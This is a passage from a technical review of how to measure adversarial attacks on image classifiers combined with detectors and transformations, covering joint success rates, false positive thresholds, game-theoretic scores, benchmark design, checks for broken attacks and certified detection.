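The ordinary and harmonic means also overstate the attacker's success, because they always lie between the two rates, while the joint rate can't exceed the smaller one. For A, the means of 0.65 and 0.55 are both above the highest possible joint rate of 0.40. An attack whose images all survive but never evade detection would have an ordinary mean of 0.5 and no successes. The smaller rate is a better summary than either mean because it is at least a true upper limit on the joint rate.

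Multiplying the survival rate by the evasion rate gives the share of images that both survive transformation and evade detection if the two outcomes are independent, or if the evasion rate is measured only on the surviving images. Otherwise the product can be too high or too low.

The limits on the joint rate can be narrow when one of the two rates is close to 0 or 1. For ECLIPSE, the joint rate is between 17.7% and 18.7% if both tests used the same images, so directly counting the images that pass both tests would add little.

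### A test of the independence assumption

Yun and colleagues checked how well a formula that assumes independence predicts the measured result. Their detector looks for layers that do not fit together as they do in clean images. They combined it with three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial images, and ran an adaptive attack. If the detector flags correctly labeled and mislabeled images equally often, system robust accuracy should be

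TPR + (1 − TPR) · a

where a is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images without the detector. The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last two follow from them:

| Accuracy without detector | TPR | Predicted system accuracy | Measured system accuracy | Mislabeled images flagged | Correctly labeled images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 74.03% | 77.44% | 75.8% | 22.4% |
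| 12.71% | 63.74% | 68.34% | 74.57% | 70.9% | 14.8% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 88.10% | 83.08% | 61.7% | 82.0% |

The formula overestimated the attacker's joint success rate for the first two classifiers and underestimated it for the third. For the third, the detector flagged 82% of the attacked images that still had their correct label but only 62% of those that fooled the classifier, so many of its flags went to attacks that had already failed. The formula predicted a joint success rate of 11.9%, almost a third below the measured rate of 16.9%.

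The third classifier also had the highest TPR of the three, at 73.03%, although its detector was the worst at catching successful attacks. This is a good reason to measure detection on those attacks separately.

Three classifiers are too few to show when the error will go one way or the other, and the paper gives no FPR for this test. The test also includes no transformation, so it measures the overlap between fooling and evasion rather than between survival and evasion. Survival and evasion could depend on each other more strongly than fooling and evasion do, as in the two-pixel example, where the detector that checked the sum caught every image that survived the blur.

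### System accuracy under adaptive attacks

The same detector's other adaptive results show how much a joint score depends on the attack, the budget and the FPR. The table gives system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale, and λ is the weight on evading the detector:

| Attack | Budget | At 5% FPR | At 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 2.6 | 75.40% | 99.58% |
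| Orthogonal PGD | 8 | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Weighted PGD, λ = 0.25 | 8 | 23.39% | 74.83% |
| Weighted PGD, λ = 1 | 8 | 20.72% | 68.53% |
| SimBA, which ignores the detector | 8 | 97.62% | 97.85% |

At an FPR of 5%, the system stopped nearly all the SimBA attacks (97.62%), but almost four in five weighted PGD attacks with λ = 1 succeeded. Yun and colleagues included SimBA, which uses no gradients, to check that the classifier was not merely masking its gradients. SimBA never queried the detector's score, so its result is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

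Weighted PGD was stronger here than orthogonal PGD, so an evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack at a budget of 8 would have overstated system robust accuracy by 13 points. The largest of the three weights tested (0.25, 0.5 and 1) was the most effective, so a larger weight might make the attack stronger still. At an FPR of 5%, the differences between weights are within the variation between runs, but they are clearer at higher FPRs.

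The gradients suggest why the weight matters. The researchers measured the cosine between the direction that favours misclassification and the direction that lowers the score for mismatched layers, where −1 means the two are opposite. On clean images the median was −0.03, so there was little conflict. On 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, the median was −0.76, and the directions conflicted for 99.8% of them. This fits the earlier point that no single weight may suit a whole attack. The table shows that the conflict makes joint success harder but doesn't prevent it.

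The ranking of detectors also changed with the attack budget. At an FPR of 5%, the earlier detector BEYOND had higher system robust accuracy under orthogonal PGD with the smaller budget (88.38% against 75.40%), but lower accuracy with the larger budget (13.80% against 33.70%).

With a classifier trained on adversarial images, system robust accuracy under weighted PGD rose to between 93.32% and 93.57% at an FPR of 5%. The comparison does not include that classifier without a detector, so it's unclear how much the detector contributed. At an FPR of 25%, BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier reached 93.20%, close to the newer detector's 93.97% to 95.40%.

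### Success at a fixed false positive rate

A joint success rate should be reported with an FPR because an operator can always lower the success rate by flagging more images. Bryniarski and colleagues build the FPR into their score, SR@N, which is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the threshold gives an FPR of N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images got the target label and the detector flagged none of them, or that all the images got the target label and the detector flagged 6%.

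The paper reports both SR@5 and SR@50, because SR@50 can separate attacks that look equal by SR@5. Against the Honeypot detector with a budget of 2.6, the orthogonal and selective attacks were almost equal by SR@5, but the orthogonal attack had an SR@50 of 93% and the selective attack 50.5%. The selective attack had pushed many images just far enough to pass the usual threshold. An FPR of 50% is impractical, but the comparison shows how far an operator could counter each attack by lowering the threshold. The paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9% against Honeypot even at an FPR of 50%, but its table contradicts this.

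As shown earlier, AUROC does not determine the evasion rate at a given threshold. It can even rank two detectors in the wrong order for an operator who needs a low FPR, as this constructed example shows:

- With the first detector, 5% of clean images score higher than every adversarial image, and the other 95% score lower than every adversarial image. Its AUROC is 95%, but at an FPR of 1% it catches no attacks.
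- With the second detector, 80% of adversarial images score higher than every clean image, and the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as clean images. Its AUROC is only 90%, but at an FPR of 1% it catches about 80% of attacks.

The drop at low FPRs can also be large in practice. For FGSM images with a budget of 8, Yun and colleagues report a TPR of 95.42% at an FPR of 10%, 86.79% at 5%, and 57.67% at 1%. System robust accuracy at an FPR of 1% was higher, at 71.43%, because FGSM left some images correctly labeled.

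Rates at fixed thresholds can also expose inconsistent results. The paper reports an AUROC of 99.99% for the combined detector against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But its table of operating points gives a TPR of 88.86% at an FPR of 5%, rising only to 93.87% at an FPR of 50%. An ROC curve through the published points can have an area of at most about 96.2%. The paper lists the same classifier and budget for both results, so some other setting must have differed.

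A threshold set on untransformed images may not keep its FPR after a transformation. In tests by Yun and colleagues, a detector with its threshold set for an FPR of 5% flagged 6.46% of clean images after a blur, 35% after added noise and 78.78% after pixelation. A detector that flags most pixelated images will also flag most pixelated attacks, which lowers the joint success rate even if it can't tell them from clean ones. The FPR reported with a joint score should therefore be measured on clean images after the same transformation.

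### Weighting by the frequency of attacks

Some scores combine performance on clean and attacked images. If a share p of uploads is adversarial, the system's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · C + p · R

where C is the share of clean images that the system labels correctly without flagging them, and R is system robust accuracy. This weighting has a clear meaning, but operators rarely know p. Yun and colleagues point out that overall accuracy is never below C · R, whatever the value of p, and choose the threshold with the highest product. The table shows their results for FGSM, with a column added for the smaller of C and R:

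| FPR | C | R | Product | Smaller of C and R | Overall accuracy if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 65.55% | 71.43% | 91.57% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 81.04% | 88.53% | 88.56% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 82.28% | 84.60% | 84.73% |

The product of C and R is highest at an FPR of 10%. But overall accuracy is a weighted average of C and R, so it can't fall below the smaller of them, which is a tighter lower bound than the product. By that measure, an FPR of 5% is better, because the minimum accuracy is 88.53%, compared with 84.60% at 10%. If at most 1% of uploads are adversarial, the paper's adjusted bound is highest at an FPR of 1%.

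When attacks are rare, overall accuracy also barely depends on R. If C is 88.7% and R is the 20.72% from the weighted PGD test, overall accuracy at p = 1% would still be about 88%. An operator who looked only at this number would not notice that nearly four in five attacks succeed.

### Weights without a clear meaning

A researcher can also choose weights by judging how important each property is. If survival has weight w and evasion has weight 1 − w, the constructed attack A scores 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w), while B scores 0.6 whatever the weight. A therefore scores higher than B when w is above 0.4 and lower when w is below 0.4. Neither ranking shows which attack produces more images that both survive and evade detection.

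An example from outside image classification shows further problems. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a malware classifier by changing numerical features of program files. They summarised its performance in a Resilience Index from 0 to 100, where higher values mean a more resilient classifier:

RI = 100 · [0.4 · (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy) + 0.4 · (1 − attack success rate) + 0.2 · (DER + 100) / 200]

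DER is the change in a second detector's detection rate from unaltered to altered files, in percentage points. The paper gives the first two terms more weight because it treats accuracy and resistance to attack as the primary aims and stealth as a secondary one. It describes this ranking as consistent with the emphasis on validity and reliability in NIST's guidance on AI risk. That may justify the ranking, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 over, say, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

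The first two terms also measure nearly the same thing. The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of altered files that the classifier gets wrong, so the accuracy under attack is one minus that rate. For FGSM, the accuracy was 47.1% and the success rate was 52.9%. Accuracy under attack therefore counts twice, with a total weight of 0.8.

The published scores do not follow from the formula:

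| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | DER | Published RI | RI from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47.1% | 52.9% | −33.31 | 54.99 | 46.9 |
| PGD | 56.3% | 43.7% | −33.31 | 49.76 | 54.7 |

The classifier's clean accuracy was 88.2%. Under the formula, it is more resilient to PGD, consistent with its higher accuracy under that attack, but the published scores reverse the order. The published DER of −33.31 also doesn't match its own definition. The second detector flagged 34.06% of unaltered files and 22.72% of altered ones, a difference of −11.34 points, and −33.31 is close to the relative change. Using −11.34 would raise both recalculated scores by about 2 points and leave their order unchanged. Readers can find these errors only because Alevcan and colleagues also published the component results.

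The index has no term for files that both fooled the classifier and escaped the second detector, so it could not give a joint success rate even with correct arithmetic and agreed weights.

### Scores from a game between attacker and investigator

All the scores so far take the attack and the threshold as given. In *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose the attack and the investigator choose the threshold. The investigator runs two tests on each image. The first adds noise, removes it again and flags the image if its label changes. The second checks for unusual patterns among neighbouring pixels. A stronger attack makes the wrong label more stable, which helps the image pass the first test, but it also disturbs the pixels more, so the second test is more likely to flag the image.

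The attacker chooses the strength of the attack. The investigator has a fixed total FPR and chooses how to divide it between the two tests. This constructed example gives the share of attacks detected under each combination:

| Investigator relies on | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 80% | 20% |
| Pixel test | 30% | 70% |

If the investigator always used the noise test, the attacker would use the strong attack, and the detection rate would be 20%. If the investigator always used the pixel test, the attacker would use the weak attack, and the detection rate would be 30%. The investigator does better by choosing a test at random, with a 40% chance of the noise test and a 60% chance of the pixel test. The detection rate is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50% for the weak attack and 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50% for the strong one. The attacker's best reply is to use each strength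 half the time. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the 50% detection rate is the score.

With more options, the investigator solves

maximise v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ · Uᵢⱼ ≥ v for every attack strength j

where xᵢ is the probability of choosing the division i, the probabilities sum to 1, and Uᵢⱼ is the detection rate for division i and strength j. The result v is the detection rate that the investigator can guarantee.

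Zeng and colleagues applied this to ImageNet photographs and four attacks. For the Carlini-Wagner attack at a total FPR of 3%, the attacker mostly chose a moderate strength, setting κ to 10 with a probability of 87% and to 5 otherwise. The investigator gave the whole FPR allowance to the pixel test with a probability of 67% and to the noise test otherwise. The detection rate was 36%, compared with 85% for an attack that shifts the positions of pixels. When the tests were used separately, the shifting attack did better against the noise test and Carlini-Wagner did better against the pixel test, so those results didn't show which attack was harder to detect overall.

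These figures assume that the investigator knows which attack to expect. In the Bayesian version of the game, the investigator knows only the probability of each attack, here 25% for each of the four. At the same FPR, detection of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 36% to 20%. This 16-point drop is the attacker's gain from keeping the method secret.

The Bayesian calculation simplifies the problem by averaging the detection tables of the four attacks position by position, which pairs the weakest setting of one attack with the weakest setting of the others. Once the investigator's strategy is fixed, each attacker picks a strength separately. The investigator might then do better with a different strategy, so the result may not be an exact equilibrium.

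The two tests ran only on images that had already received the target label, so the score also ignores how often the attack fooled the classifier. A detection rate of 20% means that 80% of those images escaped. If the attack had succeeded on only half of the eligible images, the joint success rate, meaning the share of eligible images that both received the target label and escaped detection, would be 40%. Ignoring failed attacks could also affect the strategies, because the game does not penalize an attacker for choosing a weak setting that rarely fools the classifier, provided the few successful images are hard to detect. Using the joint success rate as the payoff would correct this.

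The attackers in this game choose only from lists of strengths and do not optimise against either test, so the equilibrium is the best play only among the listed options. An attacker who used the detectors' scores could probably do better.

### Component results to report with the joint rate

A measured joint success rate of 9% means that one attack got 9% of the eligible images past one classifier and detector, at one threshold and after one transformation. It is a lower limit on what a better attack with the same budget could achieve against the same system. It doesn't show which part of the system stopped the other 91%.

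In the first example, 450 of 1,000 images fooled the classifier and 90 of those passed the detector. In another system, 100 of 1,000 images might fool the classifier and 90 of those pass the detector. Both joint rates are 9%, but the first system depends more on its detector. If an attacker learned to evade the detector completely, and as many images still fooled the classifier, the joint rate would rise to 45% in the first system but only to 10% in the second.

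The following results let a reader tell such cases apart and recalculate the score:

| Result | What it makes clear |
|---|---|
| Number of eligible images, and the rule for choosing them | The denominator, and whether it includes images mislabeled when clean |
| Number with a wrong label before and after the transformation | Whether failures come from the attack or from the transformation |
| Number of successful and unsuccessful attacks that the detector flags | Conditional evasion, and how many flags go to harmless images |
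| FPR on clean images after the same transformation | Whether a low joint rate comes from flagging too much |
| Share of clean images labeled correctly and not flagged | What the defence costs ordinary users |
| Attack, budget and knowledge of the detector | Which attackers the result covers |

The counts in the second and third rows should come from the same images. If a study publishes the number of images with each combination of outcomes, readers can calculate the joint rate, the conditional rates and any of the means.

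## How to design a benchmark that tests both properties

A joint benchmark puts the same images through the attack, the transformation, the classifier and the detector, in the order the real system uses. The evaluator should fix the images, the threshold and the list of attacks before the final run, because adjusting them after seeing the results can greatly change the joint success rate.

### Fixing the system and the data

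The evaluator first specifies the classifier, the detector, the transformations and their strengths, and whether the detector receives the image before or after the transformation. The evaluator also states the perturbation budget, with its norm and pixel scale, and whether any wrong label counts as a success.

A budget can be too large to be meaningful. Tramèr points to a detector tested on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget could turn a 3 into a real 8. The detector nevertheless missed at most 5% of the attacks, at a false positive rate of up to 20%, so the attacks must have been far from the strongest possible.

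The evaluator then divides the photographs into four sets:

| Set | Use | Problem if it overlaps with the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier training | Train the classifier | The classifier is unusually confident on images it has seen |
| Detector training | Train the detector, on attacked images if it needs them | The detector may recognise individual photographs |
| Calibration | Set the threshold, on clean images only | The measured FPR is too close to its target |
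| Final test | Run the attacks and compute the scores | |

All versions of a photograph belong in the same set, so the evaluator should split the data by photograph rather than by attacked image.

A benchmark may tune the attack on the test images themselves, because an attacker with a copy of the system can try many settings on each image and upload the best result. If the transformation is random, the evaluator should pick the best version of each image using one set of random draws and score it on new ones. Otherwise some images will appear to survive only because the draws used to choose them were lucky.

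### Clean images after the same transformation

A detector may react to compression itself. In this constructed example, it flags the following shares of images:

| Images | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 1% | 90% |

A detector that responds only to compression cannot distinguish adversarial images from clean ones at all. But a study that compared compressed adversarial images with uncompressed clean ones could still report a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. The evaluator can discover the mistake only by compressing the clean images too.

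The error can also go the other way. Blurring may lower every image's score, so the old threshold flags fewer attacks and fewer clean images. Some of the apparent evasion then disappears when the operator resets the threshold on blurred clean images. A benchmark should report two results after each transformation, one with the original threshold and one with a threshold reset to restore the original FPR. The first applies to an operator who doesn't know the images have changed, and the second measures how much information the detector has lost.

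An operator who receives both compressed and uncompressed images might use one threshold for all of them. If that threshold flags 1% of uncompressed clean images and 9% of compressed clean images, and half of the clean images are compressed, the overall false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. This average hides the ninefold difference, so the benchmark should report the FPR for each kind.

Clean and adversarial images can also differ in how they were saved. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, while researchers often resize adversarial versions and save them in a lossless format. To remove this difference, the evaluator can put the clean images through the same resizing, rounding and saving. As a further control, the evaluator can add random noise to the clean images with the same L2 norm as the adversarial perturbation. If the detector flags these noisy images as often as the adversarial ones,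 it is probably reacting to any small change.

### Transformations and attacks held back for the test

An attacker who optimises for JPEG quality settings from 50 to 90 can face three kinds of test:

| Test | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same range | Quality 72 | Whether the attack sampled enough settings |
| The same operation outside the range | Quality 30 | Whether survival extends to other strengths |
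| A different operation | JPEG2000 | Whether survival extends to other kinds of processing |

Shin and Song found that images built for heavy compression can fail under light compression, so results from the first row are weak evidence about the other two.

The benchmark should withhold some attacks from the detector's designer. This tests whether a detector trained on one attack recognises another, but only when attackers ignore the detector. An adaptive attacker should have access to everything, including the detector's training method and threshold.

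Four attacks with the same budget would show how survival and evasion affect each other:

1. A plain attack on the classifier.
2. An attack that uses EOT to survive the transformation but ignores the detector.
3. An attack that targets the detector but ignores the transformation.
4. An attack that targets both.

Comparing the first two attacks shows whether optimising for survival makes images easier or harder to detect. The fourth attack should have the highest joint success rate, because it can also produce every image the other three find. If it does worse, its optimisation has failed, and the evaluator must fix it before drawing any conclusion about the system.

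### Counting an image as safe only if every attack fails

Average detection rates for separate attacks can overstate a detector's value, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter rule. For each clean image, it runs many attacks with the same norm and budget and discards the attempts that don't fool the classifier. The image counts as detected only if the detector catches every remaining version. If a detector catches 90% of the images from each of five attacks, and its misses are independent across attacks, it catches all five versions of only 59% of the images.

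Granese and colleagues varied the loss as well as the attack method. The usual cross-entropy loss pushes an image towards a confident mistake. A loss based on Gini impurity instead moves it to where the classifier is most uncertain. They also used the KL divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance, which move the predicted probabilities away from those of the clean image.

The table shows the FPR at which each detector catches 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. The attacks are versions of PGD with a limit on the L1 distance, the sum of all the pixel changes:

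| Detector | Each loss separately | All four losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of natural images | 75.6–78.2% | 81.6% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | 49.9–83.7% | 95.4% |
| Feature density and dropout | 88.4–92.3% | 95.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 24.6–67.6% | 64.8% |
| MagNet | 93.2–93.8% | 93.7% |

Images made with the Gini loss were the easiest for the LID detector to catch and the hardest for feature squeezing. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have given feature squeezing an FPR of 25.1%, less than half its FPR for all the losses together.

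Feature squeezing did slightly better against all four losses than against the Gini loss alone (64.8% compared with 67.6%), although adding attacks should never help a defender. Granese and colleagues explain that each test discards a different set of failed attempts. If the Gini attack fails on an image but another attack works, the image is left out of the Gini result but can count as a successful detection in the combined one. A joint benchmark avoids this by keeping every eligible image in the denominator, so adding an attack can only raise the joint success rate or leave it unchanged.

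The rule also makes the score depend on the number of attacks. *MEAD* ran more kinds of attack under L∞ limits than under L1 limits, so its results aren't a fair comparison of which norm is harder to defend against. A benchmark needs a fixed, published list of attacks, and older detectors need to be rescored when the list grows.

*MEAD* applies no transformation after the attack, and its attackers do not know the detector. If a benchmark adds transformations, its scoring rule should depend on whether the attacker can predict them. Suppose one version of an image succeeds only at JPEG quality 50 and another only at quality 90, and the website uses each setting half the time. An attacker who knows the setting can always send the version that works, but one who doesn't must choose a single file and succeeds half the time. If the attacker cannot predict the transformation, the benchmark should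 average each file's success over the transformations and then take the best file. Taking the best file separately for each transformation would give a success rate of 100% in this example, twice what that attacker could achieve.

### Checking that the attacks work

A benchmark can run many attacks and still be misleading if the attacks are badly implemented. DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues introduced in 2019, tested several attacks against a wide range of defences on one platform. Nicholas Carlini published a critique the same year. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, cites that critique as having shown flaws in DEEPSEC's code and attack settings. Such errors usually make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

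Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic checks for attacks that use gradients:

| Problem | Check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use a differentiable stand-in |
| Unstable loss | Over 100 tiny random changes, the loss changes by at least 10% on average | Average over random samples, as EOT does |
| Discarded success | The last step fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image found |
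| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps supply at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Run more steps or increase their size |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a simplified model but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third problem affected the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, then the four most used Python libraries for such attacks. Each could return a failed image after finding a successful one.

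Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to published defences, using 100 images for each. One defence compressed images with JPEG, and the original attack had ignored the compression. The classifier kept an accuracy of 74%, and the fifth check showed that 78% of the images fooled the undefended model but not the defended one. When they repaired the attack, accuracy fell to 1%. (The paper's text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.)

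Repairing the attacks also lowered the accuracy of two detectors, from 77% to 1% for one part of a detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength and from 75% to 3% for deep neural rejection. In both cases, the original attacks had used poorly scaled steps and stopped too early. Standard automatic attacks were not a reliable substitute for these repairs. Against the first detector, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes reduced accuracy to 3% with one loss but only to 68% with another.

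The checks need small changes for a joint benchmark. An attack may find an image that meets both conditions and then lose it while trying to improve one of them, so the code should choose which image to save by joint success rather than by the classifier's loss. For the sixth check, an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the picture with a clean photograph of something else. The classifier would give a different label, and a detector with an FPR of 5% would pass about 95% of such photographs. An unlimited attack that can't evade the detector is therefore almost certainly broken.

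Passing all six checks does not prove that an attack is strong. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which find known kinds of bug but can't show that none remain.

### Comparing attacks at the same cost

An attack may also look strong because it used more computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes through the classifier. A forward pass computes the prediction and a backward pass computes the gradient. AttackBench saves the best image found within that budget.

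AttackBench plots the classifier's accuracy against the perturbation size for each attack. It then combines these curves into one that shows the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve is to the combined one, with 100% meaning that they are identical. AttackBench ranks the attacks by their average score over several classifiers.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks. APGD, the version of PGD with automatic step sizes, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A benchmark should therefore name each attack's library and version as well as its method.

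Optimality is relative to the attacks in the collection, so if they all share a weakness, the best one can score close to 100% and still miss many adversarial images. The score also doesn't cover detectors or transformations, and a fixed number of passes would unfairly limit some joint attacks. With 4,000 passes, plain PGD can take 2,000 steps, but an attack that samples 20 transformations at each step can take only 100, far fewer than the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed.

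Plotting joint success against the number of passes would be better than using a single cut-off. If the curve is still rising at the end, the evaluator has not measured the attack's full strength. Passes through the detector should count too, since some detectors run the classifier several times for each image.

Making the images usually takes far more computation than testing them. If each attack takes 4,000 passes per image, running five attacks on 1,000 images takes 20 million passes. Testing each of the 5,000 results under 100 random transformations takes only 500,000 forward passes through the classifier, so extensive testing adds little computation.

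### Recording the results and their uncertainty

The evaluator should store one row for each combination of photograph, attack and transformation. Each row needs:

- the correct label, and the labels given to the clean and attacked images before and after the transformation
- the detector's scores for those same images, rather than only its decisions
- the size of the perturbation in more than one norm
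- the exact transformation, the random seed and the number of passes used

With the scores, readers can calculate the joint success rate at any threshold. They can also identify camouflaged images.

A joint success rate of 9% on 1,000 photographs has a 95% confidence interval of about 7.4% to 10.9%. If no attack succeeds on 100 photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Low false positive rates are especially uncertain. A detector that flags 10 of 1,000 clean images has a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

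A comparison of two attacks is more precise when both use the same photographs. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 1,000 photographs and attack B on 70. If both succeed on the same 65, then A alone succeeds on 25 and B alone on 5, which is strong evidence that A is better. If they share only 10 successes, then A alone succeeds on 80 and B alone on 60, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two totals.

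Attacked versions of the same photograph are not independent, so the evaluator should group them when calculating a confidence interval. The evaluator should also repeat any attack that uses random starting points. The interval then accounts for the choice of photographs and the random starting points, but not for the possibility that someone will find a better attack, which is often a much larger source of uncertainty.

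### Checking a surprising claim

Claims about robust detectors are harder to judge than claims about robust classifiers, which researchers have measured for years. Tramèr proved that a sufficiently robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, so experts can use the better-known results for classifiers to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible.

Let f be a system that returns a label or rejects the image. Suppose it is robust for a clean image x with correct label y at distance ε. This means that it labels x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr builds a classifier g that never rejects. It handles an input x̂ as follows:

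1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return the same label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

The classifier g is correct for every x̂ within ε/2 of x. If f accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search in the second step always finds something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

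d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is within ε of x. As f accepts x′ and is robust at that distance, the label must be y. The third step is therefore never needed for such an image.

If an image is a single pixel with a clean value of 100, and ε is 8, the attacker of g may move the pixel by 4, to 104. If f rejects 104, g searches the values from 100 to 108. It might find that f accepts 107. That value is 7 away from the original, which is within the ε of 8, so f's label for it must be correct.

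This argument holds for each image on which f is robust, so the robust accuracy of g at ε/2 is at least that of f at ε, if a rejected clean image counts as a failure of f. Tramèr compares this result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The second step makes g unusable in practice. For a 32 × 32 colour image and a search distance of 4 levels, each of the 3,072 numbers can take 9 values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. With a neural network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image.

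The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject an image x̂ if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label, and otherwise return the classifier's label for x̂. Suppose x̂ is within ε of x, and this detector accepted it with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. This is impossible, because the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always correct. The argument needs a midpoint, which exists for the L2 and L∞ distances but not for every distance measure. This detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to another class, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

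### What the check found

Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into robust accuracies and compared them with the best classifiers known in 2022. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any of those. Four examples, with L∞ budgets on the 0–255 scale:

| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the claim | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
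| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated the results as if they held for every attack within the budget. The comparison shows how strong a claim this interpretation implies, even where the original researchers never made it.

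A suspicious result may still be true. The classifier g uses an enormous amount of computation for each image, and unlimited computation might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether it does, but gives reasons for doubt. The reduction requires no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Networks trained on adversarial images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but they do much worse on new ones.

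Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for L∞ changes of up to 4 levels, and a separate detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8. For changes twice as large, the classifier's figure was 33% and the detector's was 32%.

Passing the check is weak evidence for a detector, because the check can only identify claims that are implausibly good. The noise test passed, although Hosseini and colleagues had already shown how to evade it almost completely. An evaluator should use the best current classifiers for the check, since a claim that looked impossible in 2022 may be less surprising now.

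The proof uses only the system's final response to an upload, so it also applies when the system includes a fixed transformation. The distance ε must then refer to the original upload, and clean images that the system mislabels or flags after the transformation must count as failures in the robust accuracy. The detector can come before or after the compression.

### What a certified detector guarantees

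None of the methods described so far can rule out a better attack. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that can do so under certain conditions.

A network is L-Lipschitz if changing the image by a distance d never changes its list of logits by more than L · d. Let q be the margin, the gap between an image's highest logit and its second highest. Suppose an attack of size at most ε changes the label from y to j. Before the attack, the logit for y was higher than the logit for j by at least q(x). Afterwards, the logit for j is higher by at least q(x̂). The gap between the two logits has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂). For the L2 distance, a gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole list, so

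q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε

The detector can't compute q(x) because it never receives the clean image. But q(x) is never negative, so the detector flags every image whose margin is at most √2 · L · ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.71.

The guarantee covers every change of L2 size at most ε that alters the classifier's prediction, regardless of how the change was made or how much the attacker knows. It requires a value of L that is valid for all images. It doesn't cover larger changes or limit how many clean images the detector flags.

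Zhang and colleagues tested the fully certified version on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to have an L of 1:

| ε (L2) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

The paper's discussion gives an FPR of 35% to 41% for the fully certified detector at an ε of 0.5, but those figures are for two approximate versions. The paper also reports an FPR of 86% for a rule that flags an image if SortNet's own guaranteed radius is below ε. For the same network and constants, the two rules are algebraically identical, so the new theorem can't explain the difference.

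The inequality also gives a stronger guarantee for clean images that the detector accepts. If x and x̂ both have margins above the threshold for ε, the margins sum to more than twice that threshold, so the attack must be larger than 2ε. The setting with an FPR of 31.5% therefore catches every successful attack of up to 0.6 on an image that passed when clean. Tramèr's reduction has the same factor of two.

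### Certificates for ordinary networks

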